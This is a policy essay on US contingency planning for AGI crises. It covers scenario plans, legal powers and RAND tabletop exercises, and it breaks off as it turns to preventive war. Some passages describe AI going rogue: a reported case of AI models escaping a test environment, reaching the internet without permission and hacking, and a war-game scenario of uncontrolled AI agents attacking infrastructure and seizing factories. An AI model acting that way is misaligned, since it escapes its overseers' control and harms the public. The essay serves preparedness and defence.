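A 50 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a state that values a successful secret programme as much as it fears the penalty. If the state values success nine times as much as it fears the penalty, the chance has to be at least 90 percent. Leaders who believe that AGI would bring lasting dominance are therefore the hardest to deter, and would need much closer monitoring than leaders who expect it to be one useful technology among many.

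## Writing contingency plans for advanced AI

A warning about a rival's AGI programme could leave officials only days to decide what to do. A contingency plan records the decisions they can make beforehand, such as who will act, on what evidence and with which powers. It includes a playbook, the step-by-step instructions that officials follow once the crisis has begun.

Presidents seldom choose their crises. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back, and Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow until Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could often see the underlying trends but mostly had not planned for the worst forms they might take. Chorev and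 Predd think AI could confront leaders with a crisis in the same way this decade. If so, Washington will make much of its AGI policy in a hurry, with whatever tools it already has. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reaches the same conclusion and says governments must develop their crisis plans and tools long before the crisis.

Ordinary policymaking is too slow to fill the gap. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), notes that a federal regulation typically takes two to three years. In January 2025 Trump ordered an AI action plan, and in the 180 days before he received it, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. If that pace continued, the length would grow about ninefold between yearly reviews of a plan. Congress can move fast in an emergency. It passed the CARES Act, its main response to COVID-19, little more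 than a week after negotiations began. But a week leaves little time to work out a new policy, so it helps to have a draft ready.

There is little public sign of such preparation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting of about 80 officials and experts at the Capitol, concludes that the government has not yet developed robust contingency plans for the systemic risks of future AI. Six months before that meeting, Mitre asked senators for plans covering a Chinese lead in AI and a loss of control over an AI system. Some planning may be going on in secret, as Egan and colleagues acknowledge.

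### What goes into a plan

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, offer a method for finding out where a government is unready. They pick a threat, write a plausible story about it, ask how officials would detect it, ask how they would respond, and list the gaps. A plan needs more detail, because somebody has to carry it out:

| Part | What officials settle in advance |
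|---|---|
| Scenario | What has happened, and which assumptions it overturns |
| Trigger | The observable event that puts the plan into effect |
| Confidence | How sure they must be before taking each option |
| Decision-maker | Who decides, and who takes over if that person is out of reach |
| Legal authority | The law that permits each option |
| Options | Possible steps, from precautions to force, and the cost of each |
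| Information needed | Questions whose answers would change the decision |
| Messages | What to tell allies, the rival and the public, and in what order |
| Standing down | The evidence or date that ends the emergency measures |

A plan's trigger should be something officials can check. Participants at the Capitol meeting preferred thresholds based on abilities, such as automating research or working for long periods without supervision, to any single test of AGI. For hacking, the trigger might be a Chinese model that completes the 32-step simulated network attack in most attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts.

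Each option needs its own level of confidence. An option is worth taking when

probability that the alarm is true > harm if false ÷ (harm if false + benefit if true)

Suppose that tightening security at American laboratories would do 20 times as much good if an alarm were true as harm if it were false. It would then be worth doing whenever the probability that the alarm was true exceeded about 5 percent. If suspending chip exports would do as much harm under a false alarm as good under a true one, the threshold is 50 percent. If bombing a data centre would do 19 times as much harm as good, it is 95 percent. In the earlier invented example, where successive independent alarms raised the probability to 24, 65 and 92 percent, officials would tighten security after the first alarm and suspend exports after the second, but even the third would not justify bombing. Officials can only guess at these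 harms and benefits, but their guesses will be better if they make them before a crisis.

The decision-maker needs authority over several departments. The Pentagon's steering committee can plan for the armed forces, but it can't tell the Commerce Department to stop a shipment of chips. Egan and colleagues want a standing group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council, modeled on the government's Cyber Response Group. That group's members, senior officials from across the security agencies, meet regularly. In a serious incident they can set up a smaller team to run the response, as they did in 2020 after hackers got into federal networks through software made by SolarWinds.

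Egan and colleagues want this group to write "policy playbooks" that would list the government's powers and describe how news of a danger reaches decision-makers. Technicians already have separate playbooks for containing a cyberattack. Both kinds become outdated. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantively revise it for eight years.

### Five scenarios

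If China reaches AGI first, American officials will probably have to rely on second-hand evidence about a model they can't test. They will need to know how large the lead is and how long it will last. They will also feel most tempted to strike in this scenario, so the confidence thresholds matter most here.

If an American company develops AGI first, the best evidence will be in the United States, but someone will still have to pass it on to the government. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company whose new model speeds up AI research tenfold. A few worried employees want to warn the government, but they don't know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper's remedies include a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular interviews with developers' employees, and auditors who work inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The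 scenario is closer to reality than it was in 2024. The fictional company's previous models had sped up research two- to threefold, and the AI Futures Project now estimates that AI speeds up research at Anthropic 1.7-fold.

The company in the story keeps going because it fears that a less careful competitor would overtake it. The government could offer to hold every leading American company to the same pause. It would also have to decide what to tell Beijing and when, because Chinese leaders might assume the worst if they learned of the breakthrough from a leak.

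Whoever steals a model's weights will have a full copy before officials meet to respond. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte of data, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The government cannot reliably recover every copy afterwards, but it can limit how many copies the thief runs by restricting access to chips and rented computing. It can also ask the developer to use its own copy of the model to find and fix flaws in American software before the thief finds them. The plan for this scenario should therefore list which power companies, banks and agencies get help first.

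An AI-driven attack is harder to answer when no one knows who launched it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that AI could make some attacks very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and biological weapons with delayed effects. An attacker could also use AI to spread false evidence about who was responsible. Some attacks may have no human attacker. According to CNAS, on 21 July OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment, getting onto the internet without permission and hacking. The victim of such a break-in might well suspect a foreign government.

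Officials should begin with steps that work no matter who is responsible, such as isolating the affected networks, restoring services and treating the sick. Retaliation should require a separate and much higher level of confidence about who is responsible, which may take a long time to reach. After Chinese hackers got into American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud in May 2023, Microsoft at first gave the wrong cause, and a government review board did not publish its findings until April 2024. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues propose replacing the board with a full-time body for AI incidents that could compel companies to hand over evidence.

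Contingency plans should also cover false alarms, because someone has to call off the response. On 9 November 1979, a training exercise running on the live warning system made American screens show a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off before officers checked satellite and radar data and found no attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev later complained to President Carter about the danger. Officers resolved that alarm within minutes, but one about a Chinese AI model might stay unresolved for months. Emergency measures should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the president renews them, and the plan should include a message telling the rival that the alarm is over.

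### A worked plan for a Chinese lead

The plan below is invented for illustration. An American agency has obtained a Chinese developer's internal test results, which show that a model can complete month-long research projects without help and outperform human experts at hacking. An independent source reports that the developer has stopped accepting customers and moved its chips to research. Together these reports meet the plan's trigger. Analysts think there is a 65 percent chance that they are true. The president makes the decisions, and the national security adviser runs the response.

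On the first day, officials take only steps that would do little harm if the reports were wrong. They ask American AI companies to restrict access to their model weights, and order federal agencies to fix the most serious known flaws in their networks. Intelligence agencies start assessing whether the developer has the Chinese model under control, how many copies China can run, and whether the model is better than the best unreleased American one. If an American company has an equally good model, the problem is different and less urgent.

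The value of the lead depends on how many copies of the AI can run. The Horinger data centre, with its 81,000 H100-equivalents, could run about 10,000 copies if each needed eight. A copy running nonstop works about as many hours a week as four full-time researchers, so the site would supply the hours of some 42,000 researchers. If each copy needed 800, the site would supply the hours of about 420 researchers.

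That evening the president tells the closest allies, who may have evidence of their own. Nobody accuses Beijing, and the nuclear forces stay at their normal alert level. Officials agree on a short public statement in case the news leaks, which could cause a market panic like the one over DeepSeek's R1.

During the first week, a separate team of analysts tries to prove the reports wrong. It checks whether the two sources are independent and whether the developer's sales and electricity use have changed. Government testers visit the leading American companies and test their best internal models on the tasks from the Chinese results. If the probability is still above 50 percent on the third day, the Commerce Department suspends the developer's access to American chips and rented computing. Diplomats ask Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking equipment, to tighten their export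 controls.

The president also writes privately to Xi Jinping to explain what the United States believes and to assure him that its measures are not preparations for an attack. In the letter, the president names the acts the United States would treat as an attack, such as breaking into the networks that control nuclear weapons. The president also asks how the developer keeps the model under control, and proposes that each country warn the other if it loses control of an AI system. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for such cooperation between rivals after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, when both signed a convention on helping each other in nuclear emergencies.

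Congressional leaders receive a briefing and a bill that officials drafted long before. On the seventh day, the president decides whether to continue, escalate or stand down. If the president does nothing, the restrictions on chips and computing lapse.

For the rest of the month, officials assume that the lead is real and may last. They give American developers and network defenders priority for scarce chips, use the best American models to look for flaws in weapons, power grids and payment systems, and offer allies the same help. These steps give officials more time, but no playbook can settle in advance whether they should race, bargain or resort to sabotage.

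The plan ends early if the two sources turn out to share an origin, or if an American model matches the Chinese results. If a month of searching finds nothing either way, the decision is harder, because a well-hidden programme might leave little to find. Officials would then lift the restrictions but keep the intelligence effort going.

### The powers a president would have

Most of these steps need a legal basis. Declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives the president access to more than 130 powers in other laws. Egan and colleagues counted 71 emergencies declared since then, and presidents relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 65 of them. That act lets presidents block dealings with foreigners when a threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad. It could be used against a Chinese developer that rents American computing, but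 it is poorly suited to a model that an American company built and runs at home. Congress exempted "informational materials" from the act, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. Lawyers could make a similar argument about published model weights.

The Commerce Department can act faster. It can impose an export licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. If it has to write a new rule, it can skip the usual public comment period for "good cause", although critics say agencies overuse this exception.

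The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most useful law for dealing with American companies. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business, and section 705 lets the government demand information from industry. Biden used this section in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, and critics objected that he was stretching a defence law to regulate private companies in peacetime. That objection would be weaker if officials had evidence of a particular danger.

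However, most of the act is temporary, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its August draft of a stopgap funding law, where the neighbouring provisions run to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the stopgap on 2 September. A bill described in Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the act by five years. Until Congress passes this bill or a similar one, a plan that relies on section 705 could fail if a crisis comes during a lapse.

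Section 705 is temporary, but section 708 is permanent. It lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies and gives the companies a defence against antitrust lawsuits. Competing AI developers might need that protection before they could agree to pause together. An agreement for AI would have to be in place before a crisis, because such agreements take time to set up. The government used section 708 to coordinate medical supplies during COVID-19, but that agreement took effect only in August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began.

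Money may also be short. Congress set aside $1 billion in 2025 for purchases under the Defense Production Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists commitments totaling up to $592 million for coal plants, a coal terminal, a gas pipeline and power lines.

The federal government can quickly order its own agencies to respond to cyber threats. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives to civilian agencies. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product. The NSA has similar powers over national security systems. Neither can order a private power company to do the same, and private companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure. The government relies on these companies to share what they know about attacks, and a 2015 law protects them when they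 do. That law lapsed in September 2025. It now runs to 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The largest gap is that none of these laws clearly allows the president to order an unwilling American company to switch off a model that it runs in its own data centre. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The president might try to direct the company's chips to other work under the act's power to allocate materials and services, but the company would probably sue. If officials want a clear power to stop a model, they need to ask Congress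 for it in advance, and Congress would have to decide how to prevent a president from abusing it.

### Measures worth taking in any case

A no-regret measure is worth taking whichever scenario turns out to be true. The proposals agree most closely on the need for technical experts inside government. Egan and colleagues estimate that this would cost $59.2 million a year at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. That covers a hundred staff at $342,000 each, including overheads, plus $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel and $5 million for computing. CAISI received between $10 million and $20 million in 2025. Generous and colleagues want dedicated teams, with their equipment already in place, in case a malicious AI escapes human control. They also want researchers to have a computer, cut off from all networks, for studying how such an AI behaves.

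Sturdier infrastructure would help against a Chinese AGI, an escaped model or an ordinary criminal gang. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes resilience a central part of its strategy and puts avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race to build it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience also helps a country compete. In practice, resilience means fixing known software flaws, keeping copies of important data offline, and making sure people can run a water plant by hand.

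Backup communications are cheap by comparison. Every playbook begins with people calling each other, but in 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had penetrated deep into US telephone companies. That December, CISA advised senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The people who would manage an AGI crisis need a separate way to reach each other, an agreed meeting place, and paper copies of the playbook and phone numbers.

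One test of a no-regret measure is whether it would be worth having if AGI never arrived. Backup telephones pass this test. Generous and colleagues also suggest preparing a wide variety of weapons so that no AI breakthrough could leave the United States unable to retaliate, but this proposal fails the test because, as they admit, it could start a destabilising arms race. Even measures that pass can be hard to get adopted, because governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against dangers that may never materialise.

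### When the crisis does not fit the plan

A detailed plan can be worse than none if leaders follow it in the wrong crisis. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II thought for a few hours that France might stay out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible. In 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern war, and its only ready plan began with an attack in the west.

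Vivid scenarios also seem more likely than they are. If a scenario depends on six details, each independently 70 percent likely, the chance that all six are right is only 12 percent. An official who has spent months planning how to respond to a secret Chinese data centre may be too quick to see one in an ambiguous photograph.

Another objection Generous and colleagues raise to planning around specific threats is that AI makes them too numerous and too hard to foresee. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most difficult protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. The cost of looking for breakthroughs has also fallen sharply. Half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and about $1 million on one promising idea for breaking a code,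 whereas AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Most would be worthless, but a rival needs only one that works, and American planners can't write a separate plan for each.

They therefore recommend studying how AI changes the conditions in which threats arise, and warning about whole classes of threat. One class is untraceable attacks. A government that had practised acting without knowing the culprit would be better prepared for an untraceable virus or untraceable malware, even if it had foreseen neither.

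This approach has its own weakness, because a class of threats is too general for an official to work out whom to call or which law to use. The right response can also differ within a class. Threatening retaliation might deter a government that hoped its attack would be untraceable, but it would probably not deter an AI acting on its own. Generous and colleagues are themselves more specific when they ask for teams and equipment to deal with a rogue AI.

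Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are not predictions. Wasil and colleagues say that reality will never match a scenario perfectly, and that a threat need only be plausible to deserve a plan. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of ways AI might develop, which guards against focusing on a single scenario. Chorev and Predd add that leaders need to be ready to adapt whether they are optimistic or sceptical about AI. A sceptic could accept that argument for plans that take a few officials some months of work, but not for an expensive new weapon.

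The two approaches work best together. Planners can use classes of threat to decide which teams, powers and communications the country needs, and scenarios to find out whether they work. They can also change one fact in a scenario and see which steps still make sense. This is easier in exercises like the ones *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes. For example, if the developer in the worked plan were American, most of the first day's precautions would still be sensible, but suspending chip exports would be pointless and the letter to Xi would need rewriting.

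## Testing the plans in exercises

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis. Planners can use one to find out whether a plan works before anyone needs it. RAND has run many such games about AGI, but so far mainly to identify which plans the government lacks.

### How RAND's Day After games work

The method predates concern about AGI. RAND researchers used it to study the spread of nuclear weapons and later cyberattacks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a game about a war with Iran that the researchers ran six times in the first half of 1995, revising it as they went.

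In the AGI version, 10 to 16 players meet for two hours and need no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that the players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the president's top security officials agree on their advice. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate the person who runs it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

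The game has two turns. In the first, a specialist briefs the players on intelligence reports and news, and they discuss what the United States should aim for and which of their staffs' proposals to recommend to the president. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The players give new advice and then judge how well their first advice held up. In some runs they also discuss what earlier measures could have prevented the crisis.

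The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future, but players assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are much as they are today. The assumption keeps the briefing short, but it is risky for AI because the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts a year or more earlier between August and November 2026.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched it sort the notes into issues, capabilities and playbooks. Issues are judgments on which the players' advice depended, such as who launched an attack. Capabilities are things the players wished the government had, and playbooks are plans they wished someone had already written. The analysts also include needs that the players only implied. If a group argues for half an hour about who was responsible for an attack, the analysts may list faster attribution as a capability even if nobody asked for it. Some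 of the findings are therefore interpretations by RAND, which also wrote the scenario.

The short format lets RAND involve many people. When RAND published its first results, its researcher Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players in each run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. But 13 people sharing an hour-long turn have less than five minutes each to speak, even before subtracting time for the briefing.

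### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about a race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its model has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

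The players had to decide how much of this to believe, and some arithmetic would have helped them judge the Chinese programme. If Beijing spent half the money on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy about 3.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had only about two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Beijing would therefore have to obtain more computing power in a year than it had accumulated by then, despite export controls and Huawei's shortage of memory. The size of the budget is good evidence that China wants AGI but weaker evidence that it could meet the deadline.

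When the players discussed what was holding AI companies back, they often recommended investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving American developers access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Access to this data might speed up development, but it would also make the companies a more valuable target for spies.

Much of the players' advice depended on whether they thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage. This also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American developers but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing that would serve both countries' longer-term security.

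The players also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

People with identical evidence can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the stakes. Suppose sabotaging a Chinese data centre would do nine units of harm if the intelligence were wrong. A player who thinks second place is tolerable might put the benefit of a justified attack at one unit, and would need to be more than 90 percent sure before acting. A player who thinks second place is permanent might put the benefit at 81 units, and would act at anything above 10 percent. Better intelligence about the programme would make them agree only if it moved their confidence above 90 percent or below 10 percent.

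Predd and colleagues found that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable advantage. Officials could do much of that work now by studying how long a rival would take to copy a model, how many copies each country could run, and which military systems a better AI could defeat. They would then only have to update the answers during a crisis.

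### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran an exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack strikes self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

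The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI agents spread further.

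The government could not prepare for war with China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. To lock down networks together, American officials would have to tell their Chinese counterparts which systems the agents had entered and how. If China was the attacker, this would help it plan the next attack. But if the United States mobilised near Taiwan, Chinese leaders would be reluctant to reveal which of their own networks were infected, and the agents would keep spreading. Waiting for proof would also be dangerous, because either China or the agents could use the time.

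Washington might reduce the dilemma by limiting what it says in its first contact with Beijing. It could ask whether China had been attacked too and offer to exchange samples of the malicious code without describing the damage. Players in all four runs considered cooperation with China vital against a rogue AI and suggested setting up a back channel before any crisis.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But Smith and colleagues report that players in every run doubted whether the government could shut down so many machines. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and get help from their manufacturers, some of them foreign. They might also need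 physical switches, since a hijacked robot could ignore a remote command.

Some of the players' wishes conflicted. In every run, at least some players wanted AI research to continue during the attack because they expected to need AI for defence, but isolating data centres could stop that research. In two runs, players disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed.

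Repeating the game also revealed problems that most groups missed. Players in all four runs planned to coordinate with companies and foreign governments, but only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks.

### Other scenarios and other players

RAND's later games focus less on China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

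In other games, the danger is economic. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines 26 runs held between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every run, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work and overwhelm the safety net. The worked plan for a Chinese lead in the previous section has no step for this, and neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies could do much about it. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five exercises and other research to argue that businesses and civil society can sometimes make up for gaps in government action.

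Allied governments have also held exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes those that RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of its cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a day-long exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted in spring 2025. A joint exercise with American officials would be a useful next step, because an American plan may rely on allies to tighten export controls or share intelligence within days.

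In most RAND games the crisis follows a script, so players can't find out whether their own decisions would have made it worse. If they mobilise near Taiwan, no Chinese player responds. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent was a custom system trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An opponent like this can react to what players do, and organisers can run it many times cheaply. But because it was trained on past behaviour, it may be a poor guide to how Chinese leaders would behave if they thought AGI was months away.

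The attacks in the CSIS game were closer to present-day hacking than to AGI. Defense One (2026) reports that one involved an AI-assisted misinformation campaign and another a prompt injection, which tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. It also quotes Representative Michael McCaul saying that China is "three to five months behind us". In April, CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. Players who start with such different estimates will disagree about how much time they have, so organisers should supply an estimate or record what each player believes.

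In longer games, players have to deal with the results of their earlier choices. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers began developing in 2018, players run governments and AI companies through several years of simulated progress. After 43 games, the facilitators reported that races between players were destabilising and that unexpected crises could upset everyone's plans. Their evidence was largely their own experience of running the games, so it is better for generating ideas than for measuring how often something happens. The AI Futures Project also used tabletop exercises as one source of ideas for *AI 2040*, the full version of its *Plan A* scenario.

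### What games can and cannot show

A game can reveal that officials lack a legal power, a piece of equipment or a telephone number, but it can't show how likely the crisis is, because the designers chose it. RAND ran Viral Uplift ten times and Robot Insurgency four times, which is not evidence that an engineered virus is more likely than a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues write that they emphasised loss of control because its possible harm is often described as very large, even though it is unclear how it might happen.

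Agreement among a few groups is also weak evidence of what other groups would do. If RAND had chosen its four groups at random from everyone who might have to manage such a crisis, and all four wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI, the true share of groups that would want to could still be as low as 47 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The public's reaction came up in two of the four runs, so under the same assumption the share of groups that would raise it could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

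RAND did not choose its players at random. It invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or whose responsibilities AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in the subject, and others whom colleagues recommended. The groups also differed greatly:

| Robot Insurgency run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
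| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. Mixing backgrounds is sensible for collecting ideas, but three of these groups are a poor guide to what a president's advisers would do. RAND also made small changes between runs, so it is harder to tell whether the groups differed because of who was playing.

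Exercise designers can also protect their own assumptions from being tested. In 2002 the Pentagon held Millennium Challenge, a large exercise simulating a war in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sent orders by motorcycle to avoid American eavesdropping, then sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do. The American side then won, but the exercise no longer tested whether its plan could survive a clever opponent.

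Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that such exercises often serve as persuasion. In October, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within six to 12 months. They were also "racing to educate members of Congress". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, interprets the rehearsals as preparation for a political revolt against the companies' products. Lawson compares them with three decades of stories about cyber disaster, in which serious people imagine a catastrophe and the press treats their concern as evidence that it is coming. A RAND game in the 1990s featured devastating Iranian cyberattacks, but Lawson writes that in the current war with Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses.

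Lawson accepts that planning is necessary, and a company whose models have already hacked outsiders has good reason to rehearse. The objection is strongest when the sponsor stands to gain from a particular lesson and publishes only the frightening story. Donors to RAND's centre on AGI include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on AI risk. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings. It also publishes its method and a breakdown of its players, so readers can at least judge the evidence themselves.

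Some of the exercises on Lawson's list tested defences instead of only presenting a scenario. In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, NSA hackers used publicly available tools to break into real Pentagon networks. The Pentagon learned that its defences did not work, and the following year it set up a joint task force to defend its networks.

### Telling a test from a briefing

With fairly small changes, RAND's format could test a plan. Organisers could give the worked plan for a Chinese lead to a randomly chosen half of the groups and only the scenario to the rest. Every group would get the same tasks, such as finding, within 20 minutes, the legal power to cut off the developer's chips. An umpire who had not written the plan would mark the results. In some games the two intelligence sources would turn out to share an origin, and the right response would be to stand down. If 30 percent of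 groups succeeded at a task without the plan and 80 percent with it, 15 to 20 groups of each kind would probably be enough to show the difference. RAND has run hundreds of games and could easily run this many groups.

Even a good exercise is of little use if nobody acts on the results. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services led Crimson Contagion, a months-long exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. Federal and state officials were unsure who was in charge, and they found that supplies and money would run short. COVID-19 reached the United States a few months later, before the government had fixed these problems.

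The following questions can help a reader judge what an exercise achieved:

| Question | It tested a plan if | It mainly raised awareness if |
|---|---|---|
| What did players work from? | They had a written plan with triggers and deadlines | They had a scenario and a list of options |
| Who played? | The people who would do the job, or their deputies | Interested people who accepted an invitation |
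| What did they have to do? | Draft orders, find legal powers and reach each other on backup telephones | Discuss the crisis and make recommendations |
| Who played the rival? | Someone free to surprise the organisers | Nobody, because the crisis followed a script |
| Could the alarm be false? | Some versions required players to stand down | The threat was always real |
| Could the plan fail? | Organisers wrote down beforehand what would count as failure | Any outcome would have produced a lesson |
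| What happened next? | A named official fixed the faults and ran the exercise again | The organisers published a report |

The four Robot Insurgency runs raised awareness and produced a useful list of missing plans. Smith and colleagues propose giving future players playbooks to criticise. Players might find obvious mistakes that way, but if they had to carry out a playbook under time pressure, they would also find the steps that nobody knew how to perform.

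## How a race to AGI could start a war

In RAND's game about rival AGI programmes, Predd and colleagues found that players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response to China. Officials in Washington and Beijing might reason the same way in a real race. Steps that either government took only to protect itself could then frighten the other into attacking.

The argument starts from the belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain a large and lasting advantage. Leaders who believe this can't see clearly how far their rival has got, so they have to allow for it being ahead. Because coming second looks intolerable to them, they hurry, and they hide their best work so that the rival can't copy it. This makes the rival more afraid and less able to estimate their progress, so it hurries and hides its work too. Eventually one government decides it is about to lose and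 attacks, or it mistakes an accident for the start of an attack and hits back.

A government that feared losing the race might attack its rival to stop it from becoming stronger later. This would be a preventive attack, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that seems imminent. The political scientist Karl Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to AGI. His essay appears in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The targets he lists include data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against nuclear weapons programmes.

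Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that AGI would let the United States dominate other nuclear powers, but they warn that a rival who feared this might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. A private company's work could be enough to cause that fear. Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments about superintelligence and war, starts from the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.

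### What stops rivals from making a deal

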